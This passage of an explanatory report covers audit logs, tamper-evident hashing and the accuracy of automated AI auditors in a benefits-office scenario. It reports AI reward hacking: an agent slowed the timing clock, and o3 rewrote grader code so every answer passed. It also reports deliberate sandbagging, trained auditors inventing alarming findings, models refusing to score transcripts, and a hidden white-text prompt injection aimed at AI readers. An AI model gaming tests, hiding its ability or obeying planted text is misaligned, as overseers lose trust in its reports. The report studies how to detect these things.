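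An audit record may show only that somebody looked at the case, like the health-plan logs that Knight criticised. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to say which version of the model produced the recommendation, what confidence score the clinician saw or whether there was still time to intervene. The post has no figures on how common this is. Royce Priem, replying on the forum, adds that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision. If the software doesn't capture the screen then, nobody can recreate it with certainty later.

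### What each use needs

Appeals are only one use of a record, and different uses need different fields.

| Use | Fields needed |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing one decision | Documents and data the adviser received; versions of the model, its settings and the office's rules; the output; the caseworker's screen; the decision |
| Answering an appeal | The facts and rule applied; the caseworker's reasons; the letter as sent; later corrections |
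| Finding patterns across cases | Type of claim, kinds of document, model version, output, decision and appeal result, in the same format for every claim |
| Testing the reviewers | Caseworker's identity; time spent; pages opened; any answer given before seeing the recommendation; whether the office seeded the error |
| Investigating an incident | Exact times; accounts that read or changed anything; software changes; alerts and who received them |

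Caseworkers must not see the field that marks seeded errors, or they will know which claims are tests. The office also needs full records of both approvals and overrides. In the earlier example, caseworkers approved 200 wrong recommendations a month, and a log of only overrides would contain none of them.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. Companies should be able to name the reviewer, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene and whom they then contact. These details stay the same for thousands of claims, so the office can store them once and have each record point to the version in force at the time.

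The record needs separate fields for the adviser's inputs and the caseworker's screen because the two can differ. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Connecticut lawsuit, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a man representing himself hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings. Most of it told any AI system reading the document to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide the case. If a claimant did the same in a letter to the benefits office, a screenshot would show an ordinary letter, and only the text the adviser received would reveal the instruction.

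When several AI systems pass work to each other, the record has to cover each step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls such a record *decision–action lineage*, an auditable chain from the source data to the final action and its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents.

### The record of one refused claim

The table gives a complete record for a hypothetical claim. The office's rules set an income limit of £1,600 a month, not counting one-off back pay.

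| Field | Entry 204,417 |
|---|---|
| Claim | B-20817, received 3 March 2026 |
| Inputs | 23 scanned pages and the text the adviser extracted from them, with a digital fingerprint of each |
| Model version | Adviser 3.2, settings file 14 |
| Rules version | Income rules in force from 1 January 2026 |
| Output | Refuse; monthly income £1,720; confidence 93% |
| Adviser's stated reason | "Income exceeds the limit (page 12)" |
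| Caseworker's screen | Saved image showing the recommendation, the confidence score and a quote from page 12, with page 13 listed but closed |
| Available actions | Approve, override or mark as unclear |
| Pages opened | Page 12 (February payslip) for 41 seconds; page 13 (employer's letter) not opened |
| Time spent | 10 March, 10:14:05 to 10:17:35 (3 minutes 30 seconds) |
| Decision | Recommendation approved; benefit refused |
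| Caseworker's reason | "The February payslip on page 12 shows £1,720, which is over the limit." |
| Identity | Caseworker 07, signed in with a personal account |
| Letter | Version 2, same fingerprint as the approved letter, sent 11 March |
| Seeded error | No (hidden from caseworkers) |
| Later corrections | Entry 218,190, 21 April: appeal officer 03 finds that £240 of the February pay was back pay. Countable income is £1,480. Refusal reversed. |

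Both the adviser and the caseworker read the payslip correctly. The mistake was missing the employer's letter on page 13, which explained the back pay. If the record had held only a name and a timestamp, the appeal officer could have reversed the refusal but not worked out how the mistake happened. The fuller record also lets the office list every refusal in which the file contained an employer's letter that the caseworker didn't open, and check those claims for the same mistake.

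The appeal officer added the correction as a separate entry and left the original unchanged. If the officer had overwritten £1,720 with £1,480, the file would make it look as if the caseworker had seen an income under the limit and refused the person anyway.

Saving an image of the screen for each claim takes little storage. At about 200 kilobytes an image, 10,000 claims a month would take up two gigabytes. The stronger objection to saving these images is that every one contains personal data.

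### Approving an exact version

A record of approval is of little use if it's unclear what the person approved. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal dealt with a petition full of false citations, including a case that didn't exist. The lawyer said he normally had AI software research and write a first draft, then verified every citation and revised the text himself. He said he had done so this time too and had removed the fake cases, but had worked from the wrong version while making final edits and filed the AI's original draft.

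The court ruled that the mix-up did not excuse the lawyer and referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. He promised to confirm in future that he was filing the correct draft. That remedy depends on him not making the same mistake again. Hopkins would instead tie each approval to a specific version, so that nobody can quietly replace what the reviewer checked.

Software can do this with a *cryptographic hash*, the digital fingerprint in the table above. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common standard, the string has 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. At the benefits office, the procedure would be:

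1. The software creates the final refusal letter and calculates its hash.
2. The caseworker reads that letter and approves it, and the software stores the hash with the approval.
3. Just before sending, the mailing system calculates the hash of the letter it is about to send.
4. If the two hashes match, the letter goes out. If not, the system blocks it and asks for a new approval.

The approval should cover the claim file in the same way. If a new payslip arrives after the caseworker approves the refusal but before the letter goes out, the file's hash changes and the claim goes back to the caseworker.

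Binding the approval to a hash of the document would have stopped the wrong draft from going out in Florida, but the petition would still have failed. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal noted that the supposedly corrected version also left out the controlling law, which had been settled since at least 1979 and meant that the court had no jurisdiction. A hash guarantees that the document sent is the one the reviewer approved, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer should have approved it.

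The judges also had only the lawyer's word that he had prepared a corrected draft before filing. If he had recorded its hash with an outside service at the time, he could have proved that the draft existed by then, though not that he had meant to file it.

### How a chain of hashes reveals changes

An official who wants to hide a mistake may try to edit the record afterwards. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable because each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry n is:

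hash(n) = H(contents of entry n, hash(n−1))

The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204,417 | Refusal approved; page 13 not opened | 9b02 | a3f1 |
| 204,418 | Another claim granted | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 204,419 | Another claim refused | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose a manager at the office wants to cover for the caseworker after the appeal:

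1. The manager changes "not opened" to "opened" in entry 204,417.
2. An auditor recalculates the hash of that entry and gets 51d8.
3. Entry 204,418 still contains the old hash, a3f1. The two don't match, so the auditor knows that someone has tampered with the log.
4. The manager could replace a3f1 with 51d8 in entry 204,418. But that changes the hash of entry 204,418, which then no longer matches the one in entry 204,419.

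To hide the edit, the manager would have to recalculate every later entry. An ordinary computer can do that for the office's whole log within seconds, so someone with full control of the log can produce a false chain with no visible break. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The chain protects the record only if someone else holds a copy of a recent hash.

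### Finding one entry among a million

Checking a single entry in a hash chain can be slow. An auditor who holds only the newest hash has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end of the log, which requires seeing all the later entries. In a log with a million entries, that could mean nearly a million calculations.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the software first hashes each one. It then hashes A's and B's hashes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get a single value, the *root*, which depends on all four entries.

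To prove that entry C is in the log, the office gives the auditor C, the hash of D, and AB. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with D's to get CD, and then combines CD with AB. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, C is in the log and hasn't changed since the office calculated the root.

A proof for a log of four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million entries therefore need about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576), which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The benefits office's 120,000 claims in a single year need only 17. A claimant could receive her own record with such a proof and check it without seeing anyone else's file.

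### A copy the office can't change

The office has to store the root where its managers, its IT staff, the vendor and any AI agent working in its systems cannot alter it. It could send the root and the number of entries to the appeal tribunal or a public audit body every night. If anyone later rewrites those entries, their root will no longer match the one sent that night.

Someone can still edit an entry undetected for up to a day after it is written, because a change made before the nightly transfer leaves no mismatch. Sending the root every few minutes would shorten that period with little overhead. The recipient should also check that each new tree keeps all the old entries and only adds to them, which takes another short proof.

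The root can reveal a change to the log but can't restore the original, so the office also needs a full copy, encrypted and stored under separate control. Without that copy, a dishonest administrator could delete the log, and the tribunal would know only that something was missing.

### What hashes cannot prove

A hash shows that an entry has not changed since the hash was calculated, but the entry may have been false when the software stored it. Hopkins describes another case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither made nor certified them. A hash chain would not have revealed the false certification. Opposing counsel discovered it by obtaining an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places, and by contacting the transcriber.

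The benefits office can check some entries in a similar way, by ringing the employer about a payslip or comparing the log with data from another system. If the mailing system sent 10,000 letters in a month and the log contains 9,990 decisions, ten are missing. A hash chain alone would not reveal this, because an event that was never logged doesn't break the chain. The records of the Hugging Face incident, which a later section covers, had gaps and false entries.

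No record can prove that the caseworker thought about the claim either. Soares (2026) writes for Narrativa, which sells software for recording reviews, but concedes in *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it* that even a detailed workflow "cannot record cognition". The caseworker may have spent the 41 seconds on page 12 reading the payslip, or answering the phone while it was open.

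Some fields are still better evidence than others. If page 13 was never opened, that is fairly strong evidence that the caseworker didn't read it, but opening page 12 is only weak evidence that they read that page. A written reason that mentions £1,720 makes it more likely that the caseworker looked at the payslip, though they could have copied the figure from the adviser's recommendation. Results on seeded errors are more informative, because a caseworker who approves without thinking will miss most of them, but they are evidence of how a caseworker usually works, not of what happened on claim B-20817. They could still help an organisation if a court has to assess its reviews, since Uber lost its Dutch appeal partly for lack of concrete examples.

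If managers start judging caseworkers by the time field, it will become worthless, because anyone can leave a page open while making coffee.

### Whether to believe the adviser's reasons

The adviser's stated reason, "Income exceeds the limit (page 12)", contains two claims. The first is that page 12 shows an income above the limit, which anyone can check by opening the page. The second is that the adviser recommended refusal because of that income. This is much harder to check, because a language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates the recommendation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes what produced the recommendation.

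Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to questions for AI models that write out their reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for an adviser bought today, but the office could repeat the experiment on its own adviser.

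Stated reasons can also be wrong about the case itself. The Florida petition claimed that the court had "repeatedly entertained, and granted" this kind of request, and cited a decision that did not exist. In the trial with medical citations described earlier, physicians were much worse at resisting wrong advice when a source appeared to support it. An appeal officer who reads the adviser's reason before the file could be misled in the same way the caseworker was.

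The office should therefore store the adviser's reason, labelled as the adviser's and separate from the caseworker's. It can also test the reason by running the claim again with one fact changed. If the income is set to £1,480 and the adviser still recommends refusal, income did not decide the recommendation. If the adviser now recommends granting the benefit, income mattered, though something else may have mattered too. The office could then restore the original income and change the claimant's postcode, which should make no difference.

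This test works only if the office has kept the exact inputs and settings and can still run the same version of the model. A language model may also give different answers to the same input, so the office would have to run each version of the claim several times. Vendors retire old models, so it would be worth asking for a contract that keeps them available throughout the appeal period.

### Logging under the AI Act

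The EU's AI Act requires far less detail than the record above. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after its sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation, but the listed purposes don't include answering an individual's appeal.

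Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

There is no such list for a benefits adviser, so the office could arguably comply with a log that omits what the caseworker saw, how long they took and why they agreed.

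Article 26(6), set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the vendor must keep them, and the office should secure access to them by contract. Article 21 gives authorities, but not claimants, access to the provider's logs on a reasoned request.

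Six months may be too short a time to keep logs that a claimant needs for an appeal. If the office kept logs for only the minimum period, it could delete those for claim B-20817 in September 2026, before a claimant who found the employer's letter in October could use them. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator in 2030 could read in detail how the adviser worked but have no logs of how it handled her claim. The phrase about the system's purpose gives the office a good reason to keep logs for at least as long as claimants can appeal.

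The Digital Omnibus delayed Articles 12, 19 and 26, generally until 2 December 2027, without changing their wording. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, the Act covers most high-risk systems put into service before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An office that puts its adviser into service before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore have until August 2030.

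### What medicine makers already have to record

Drug companies have faced stricter rules for decades. Part 11 of the US food and drug regulations, available on the government's eCFR website, requires them to use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. Changes must not obscure earlier information. Companies must also limit access to authorised people and be able to give inspectors complete, human-readable copies of records. They must keep each audit trail for at least as long as the record it covers.

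That last rule would require the benefits office to keep the log of a decision for as long as it kept the decision. Recording the correction on claim B-20817 as a separate entry fits the rule against obscuring earlier information. Part 11 requires a "secure" trail but doesn't prescribe hash chains, so a company can comply by using other controls.

The software company IntuitionLabs notes that the Food and Drug Administration announced in 2003 that it would not enforce Part 11's audit-trail requirements for the time being, although Part 11 stayed in force and companies still had to meet the underlying manufacturing rules. Soares points out that Annex 11, a European counterpart, requires companies to review their audit trails regularly. The same duty would be useful for a benefits office, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody recalculates the hashes.

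Neither set of rules was written for AI. They establish who changed a record and when, which is simpler than establishing whether somebody reviewed a recommendation properly.

### Keeping less about people

A record detailed enough to reconstruct why a claim was refused contains the claimant's pay, employer and perhaps illnesses. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary, and the Digital Omnibus confirms that data-protection law applies to data processed under the AI Act. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, recommends a cautious reading of the AI Act's Article 12, which means logging only what the article's three purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible.

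Following this advice strictly would remove much of what a claimant needs for an appeal, such as the caseworker's reason and the screen. A public office has good reason to keep those fields anyway, because it must be able to explain and defend its decisions. But it should state that purpose openly and set a deletion date, rather than keep everything in case it proves useful.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one, so the usual solution is to keep personal documents outside the chain and store only their hashes in it. An office can then delete a payslip without breaking the chain.

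A plain hash doesn't hide short pieces of data, such as a claimant's income. There are only a million possible amounts between £0.01 and £10,000, so a computer could hash them all almost instantly and find the one whose hash matches. The software should add a long random number to the data before hashing it, store that number with the document, and delete the two together. After that, nobody can work back from the hash to the income. A regulator might still treat the remaining hash as personal data if the office can link it to a claimant, so the office should delete the claim number too.

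The audit record also affects caseworkers' privacy. Logging every page they open and how long they spend on it is close surveillance, and it could make them hesitate to disagree with the adviser or to take time over a hard case. The office could give managers only team totals and let an appeal officer or investigator see an individual's timings for a particular claim. The software should also log each time someone looks up those timings.

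## How automated auditors work and how accurate they are

The benefits office stores 10,000 audit records a month, too many for its staff to reread on top of their other work. An automated auditor can read every record and send only the suspicious ones to a person. How much this helps depends on how many wrong recommendations it flags and how many correct ones it flags by mistake.

### From a written standard to a flag

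An automated auditor is usually a general-purpose language model with special instructions. The process has six steps:

1. People write down what counts as a problem.
2. Software gathers the material to check, such as a claim file or a log, and splits it up if it is too long.
3. The model reads the material, either in one pass or in several steps with tools for opening files, looking up figures and running code.
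4. The model gives the case a score and a reason.
5. Software compares the score with a threshold that people have set.
6. If the score reaches the threshold, a person receives a flag, ideally with the page or log entry that supports it.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes the full instructions for such an auditor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wanted to detect *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent games a test instead of doing the task. The instructions list what counts as reward hacking, such as changing the scoring program or rewriting tests to make them easier, and what doesn't, such as using an approximation that the task allows. Because transcripts of an agent's work can be very long, software cuts them into pieces and repeats the first five messages with each piece, so that the auditing model can always see the task. The model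 then returns a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating), with a reason.

The benefits office could write a similar standard for refusals. It might require the auditor to flag any refusal that counts one-off back pay as income, and to ignore clumsy wording in the refusal letter. The auditor would need the employer's letter on page 13 to find the mistake in claim B-20817, but the adviser's stated reason refers only to page 12.

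Writing a good standard takes several attempts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes how a team gave Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, a rough description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts. The model drafted a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which the team rewrote by hand where necessary. They tried the draft on 100 random runs, read cases the auditor had marked as severe, and revised the standard. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sceptically recheck every severe flag.

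Lowering the auditor's threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. This adjustment works only if the scores are spread out, and METR found that its auditors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. In one transcript, an agent that had to speed up a program instead made the clock that timed it run a thousand times too slowly. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this a 0, so only a threshold that flagged every transcript would have caught it.

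### Checking the auditor against human labels

Researchers measure an auditor's accuracy by running it on cases that people have already labelled and calculating its catch rate and false-alarm rate. Both rates change with the threshold for flagging a case, so researchers often fix one and report the other. METR fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% because that was roughly the share of transcripts its staff had time to review during an evaluation.

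Another common measure is the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold at once. It is the probability that the auditor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1. METR's best auditors reached 0.96 for detecting reward hacking. The AUROC is useful for comparing auditors, but it gives weight to thresholds that no office would choose, including ones that flag half of all correct claims.

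All these measures treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the office tests an auditor on 1,000 claims that its staff have marked as correct, but 60 of the claims are wrong. An auditor with a 95% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 57 of those 60 and 47 of the other 940. The office counts all 104 flags as false alarms, including the 57 mistakes its staff missed, and reports a false-alarm rate of 10.4%, more than twice the true rate.

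Wrong labels can also make an auditor look more accurate than it is. If the staff and the auditor both wrongly count back pay as income, the staff label a wrongful refusal "correct", the auditor doesn't flag it, and the office counts this as a success for the auditor. An office can reduce this problem by having several people label each test case separately, although that won't help if they all misunderstand the same rule.

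The measured catch rate also depends on how researchers find their bad cases. METR searched for keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", looked into suspiciously high scores and used some automated classification, then had people review the results. Cheating that left none of these signs is probably missing from the test, so the catch rate may overstate how much an auditor would catch at an organisation whose problems are better hidden.

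### METR's test and a rerun with newer models

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 AI models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them. METR labels the other 8,229 as presumed harmless but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong, so it measured its auditors only on the reviewed transcripts.

In 103 of the reviewed MALT transcripts, models reward hack without being told to, by breaking or ignoring a task's rules. The other main category is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately hides its ability. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do things such as sabotage tasks, refuse them or imitate a weaker model. This produced 1,505 transcripts. Another model then removed mentions of these instructions from the written reasoning, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed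 to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, METR's best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward-hacking figure is based on only about 100 cases, so it has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points from chance alone. The sandbagging figure is based on many more cases, but they are artificial. A model that was really hiding its ability might not write down its plan, and METR advises against relying on auditors of this kind to catch sandbagging.

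METR also tried hiding the agents' written reasoning from the auditors. This made the auditors worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because cheating leaves traces in the code. Rewriting the reasoning to be vaguer, or in a mixture of languages, had little effect.

The test was also easier than most real audits because it compared each kind of misbehaviour only with harmless transcripts. When METR added transcripts with other kinds of misbehaviour, the auditors often confused reward hacking with sandbagging. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know that something is wrong, but an office that wants to count misread payslips separately from outdated rules would have to test whether its auditor can tell them apart.

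A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the test for *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), using two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor flagged, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solved programming problems. After finding that its program shared some code with the grader, o3 changed that code so that every answer passed.

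The higher catch rate may be due more to different settings or test cases than to newer models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the rerun, gives GPT-5 a catch rate of about 98% on reward hacking. GPT-5 was already METR's best auditor in 2025, when METR ran it without extended reasoning. METR also made only about two-thirds of the transcripts public, so the rerun may have used different cases. For sandbagging, the rerun found hardly any improvement.

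Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to score the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's instructions to keep the results comparable. A case without a score is easy to mistake for a case without a problem. If the office's software treated a missing score as a zero, it would pass any claim the auditor refused to score, and an upgrade to a newer model could suddenly introduce such refusals.

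### Why most flags can be false

The office also needs to know what share of flags are real, which statisticians call *precision*. With e as the base rate, d as the auditor's catch rate and f as its false-alarm rate, the formula is:

Precision = e·d / (e·d + (1−e)·f)

The numerator is the share of all claims that are wrong and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all claims that are correct but flagged.

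Suppose the office's auditor has a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It checks 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong:

- 400 × 0.95 = 380 real errors flagged, and 20 missed.
- 9,600 × 0.05 = 480 correct recommendations flagged.
- 380 + 480 = 860 flags, of which 44% are real.

When there are 24 correct recommendations for every wrong one, an auditor that judges 95% of each kind correctly is mistaken in more than half of its flags. The 5% of correct recommendations it flags by mistake outnumber the 95% of wrong ones it catches. According to OpenTools, Hall and Thompson arrive at a similar ratio for agent logs, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

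The next table shows the same auditor with different base rates.

| Wrong recommendations in 10,000 | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 83% | 100 |
| 400 | 380 | 480 | 44% | 20 |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% | 0.5 |

With only ten errors, a reviewer would have to check about 54 flags to find each real error. After a few hundred false alarms, the reviewer can reasonably expect the next flag to be false too, and may start dismissing flags without reading them.

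An auditor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common the problem is, so precision in a test is a poor guide to precision at work. METR's reviewed transcripts include about 1,500 artificial sandbagging cases and 1,014 harmless ones. With a 78% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 96% of an auditor's flags on those transcripts would be correct. If only one real transcript in 1,000 contained sandbagging, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct at the same rates. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for both rates and calculate precision using the organisation's own base rate.

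For half of its flags to be correct, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 4% if 400 recommendations are wrong, and about 0.1% if only ten are. It is also hard to test for a rate that low. At 0.1%, METR's 1,014 harmless transcripts would produce about one false alarm, too few to tell 0.1% from 0.3%.

Training can also increase false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it for how worrying its findings were, and then for correctly identifying a behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. False alarms stayed low only when training also included models with no planted behaviour. A benefits office that tested its auditor only on known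 errors would miss this problem, so its tests should also include plenty of correct claims.

### Estimating errors without finding them all

Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable for tasks that require catching nearly every case. The benefits office's figures show how both can be true.

If the office knows the auditor's catch rate and false-alarm rate, it can work backwards from F, the share of claims that the auditor flags:

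e = (F − f) / (d − f)

The auditor flagged 860 of 10,000 claims, or 8.6%. That gives (0.086 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.04, the correct base rate of 4%. The office can make this estimate without anyone opening a flagged claim because it knows the rates of false alarms and missed errors and can correct the total for them.

It can't correct for them in an individual claim, so an accurate estimate of the office's error rate doesn't help a claimant whose benefit was wrongly refused. The 20 missed errors are among the 9,140 unflagged claims, and nothing in the auditor's output separates them from the rest. To be sure of finding all 20, someone would have to review all 9,140. Lowering the threshold might catch some of them, but it would add more false alarms and still miss any error with a score of 0.

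The estimate also depends on the accuracy of both rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 860 flags would imply a base rate of about 5%. That error may be tolerable when the office wants to know whether hundreds of claims contain errors, but the method does not work for rare problems. An auditor that checks 10,000 correct claims raises about 500 flags. Ten errors would raise the expected total to 509, but chance alone can easily change a month's total by 20.

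Comparing months is safer, provided that neither rate changes. If the adviser's errors doubled from 400 to 800, the auditor would raise about 1,220 flags instead of 860, and the office would notice the increase even if it had measured the two rates slightly wrong. But a change in the claims, such as a new form that confuses the auditor, could produce the same jump, so people would still need to check a sample before blaming the adviser.

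### Nine lookups

An auditor's catch rate also depends on how much evidence it examines. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with financial briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer was the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a tool that showed one line of one company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief.

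Lijo gave the reviewer a fixed number of lookups and tested each number on 25 briefs with errors:

| Lookups | Errors caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| 1 | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| 3 | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 9 | 25 of 25 | 100% |

The 0% is partly a result of the scoring, which counted an error as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the right figure. The reviewer could hardly do that without seeing the accounts. The first lookup was unusually useful because the reviewer chose the faulty line 32% of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. Some errors were visible in the brief itself. For instance, when the wrong figure came from another company, the same number appeared twice.

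In a second experiment, the reviewer chose how much to check. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes' work and each missed error as ten hours' work, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked either every line or none. It checked nothing in three-quarters of the briefs when the rate was 2%, and checked every line when the rate was 10% or higher.

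The reviewer did worse when Lijo misled it about the error rate. He told it that the rate was 3% for 40 briefs when the true rate was 30%. It made no lookups in 29 of them, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. When he gave it the correct rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then looked nothing up.

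The reviewer corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. It missed the others because it had not looked up the relevant lines. A high advertised accuracy has a similar effect on human reviewers. This was a small experiment by one researcher with one reviewer model and planted errors, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work.

Still, the benefits office's adviser is wrong in 4% of claims, just below the error rate at which this reviewer's instructions made a full check worthwhile. An auditor given that rate and similar costs might skip most of the files. The office can prevent this by requiring certain lookups for every claim, such as opening each payslip and employer's letter, and checking the log to confirm that the auditor made them.

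### An audit of 34,285 test questions

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an auditor with much more freedom to investigate. It looked for faults in *benchmarks*, the sets of tasks researchers use to measure AI models. A faulty task might require a program that isn't installed, or reject a correct answer because of a missing line break.

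One AI agent collects a benchmark's files and lists them in a standard format. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.7, opens and searches the files and runs commands. For each fault, it reports a category, a severity score from 0 to 2, the files that support the finding, an explanation and a suggested fix. A score of 2 means the fault makes the task unsolvable.

In 168 benchmarks with 34,285 tasks, the auditor reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Nobody had a complete list of the real faults to check these reports against. A benchmark's authors are usually best placed to write such a list, but they had overlooked the faults themselves.

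Wang and colleagues therefore looked for faults that other people had found independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed corrections for 21 issues. The auditor found 14 of them, or 17 if partial matches count. It reported 24 findings on those tasks, so its precision against the maintainers' list was 58%. That figure is a minimum, because a real fault that the maintainers had missed counts as a false alarm. Wang and colleagues also reviewed by hand 11 findings on tasks outside the list and confirmed eight.

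They also checked a sample of 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, fully confirming 73% and judging another 18% partly right. Reviewers started from the auditor's explanation, which may have made them more inclined to agree, as written explanations did in some of the experiments with doctors.

The auditor's estimate of the share of faulty tasks may be more reliable than its individual findings. It flagged 25.7% of tasks. If 73% of those had a real major fault and the auditor caught two-thirds of all such tasks, the true share would be 25.7% × 0.73 / 0.67, or about 28%, because its false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different samples and the catch rate comes from a single benchmark.

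The auditor has more freedom to investigate than BenchGuard, an earlier system that follows a more structured series of checks, but it did not always find more faults. With the same underlying model, the auditor found 15 of the 24 known faults in one set, and BenchGuard found 13. In another set of 12, both found ten.

In eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues compared an automated audit of the task files alone with one that also included logs of AI agents attempting the tasks. With the logs, the auditor reported major faults in an extra 8.5% of tasks on average. Only about half of the major faults it reported with the logs had also been rated major from the files alone, since some faults appear only when a task runs. At the benefits office, an auditor that reads only the claim file could discover that the refusal of claim B-20817 was wrong, but it would also need the audit record to discover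 that the caseworker never opened page 13.

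## What automated auditors miss and what human reviewers miss

The auditor in the benefits office's example catches 380 of the adviser's 400 monthly errors and misses 20. The missed errors could come from all kinds of claim or have a single cause. Suppose the adviser wrongly refuses 20 people each month because nobody scanned a letter from their employer. An auditor that missed all 20 of those errors and caught the rest would still have a catch rate of 95%, but its catch rate for claimants with an unscanned letter would be zero.

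### Facts outside the file

An automated auditor of financial advice can confirm that a client's file contains a meeting note, a risk questionnaire and a signed report, but the advice may still be unsuitable. Suppose the client mentioned a plan to buy a house next year, and the adviser forgot to write it down and recommended locking the money away for five years. The file would still be complete and consistent. This is a good reason to leave judgements of suitability to people, as the BareRock specialist proposed.

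A false entry can be worse than a missing one because it leaves no gap for an auditor to find. An auditor that relied on the AI note-taker's false record of suicidal thoughts might flag the human adviser for ignoring a client in danger.

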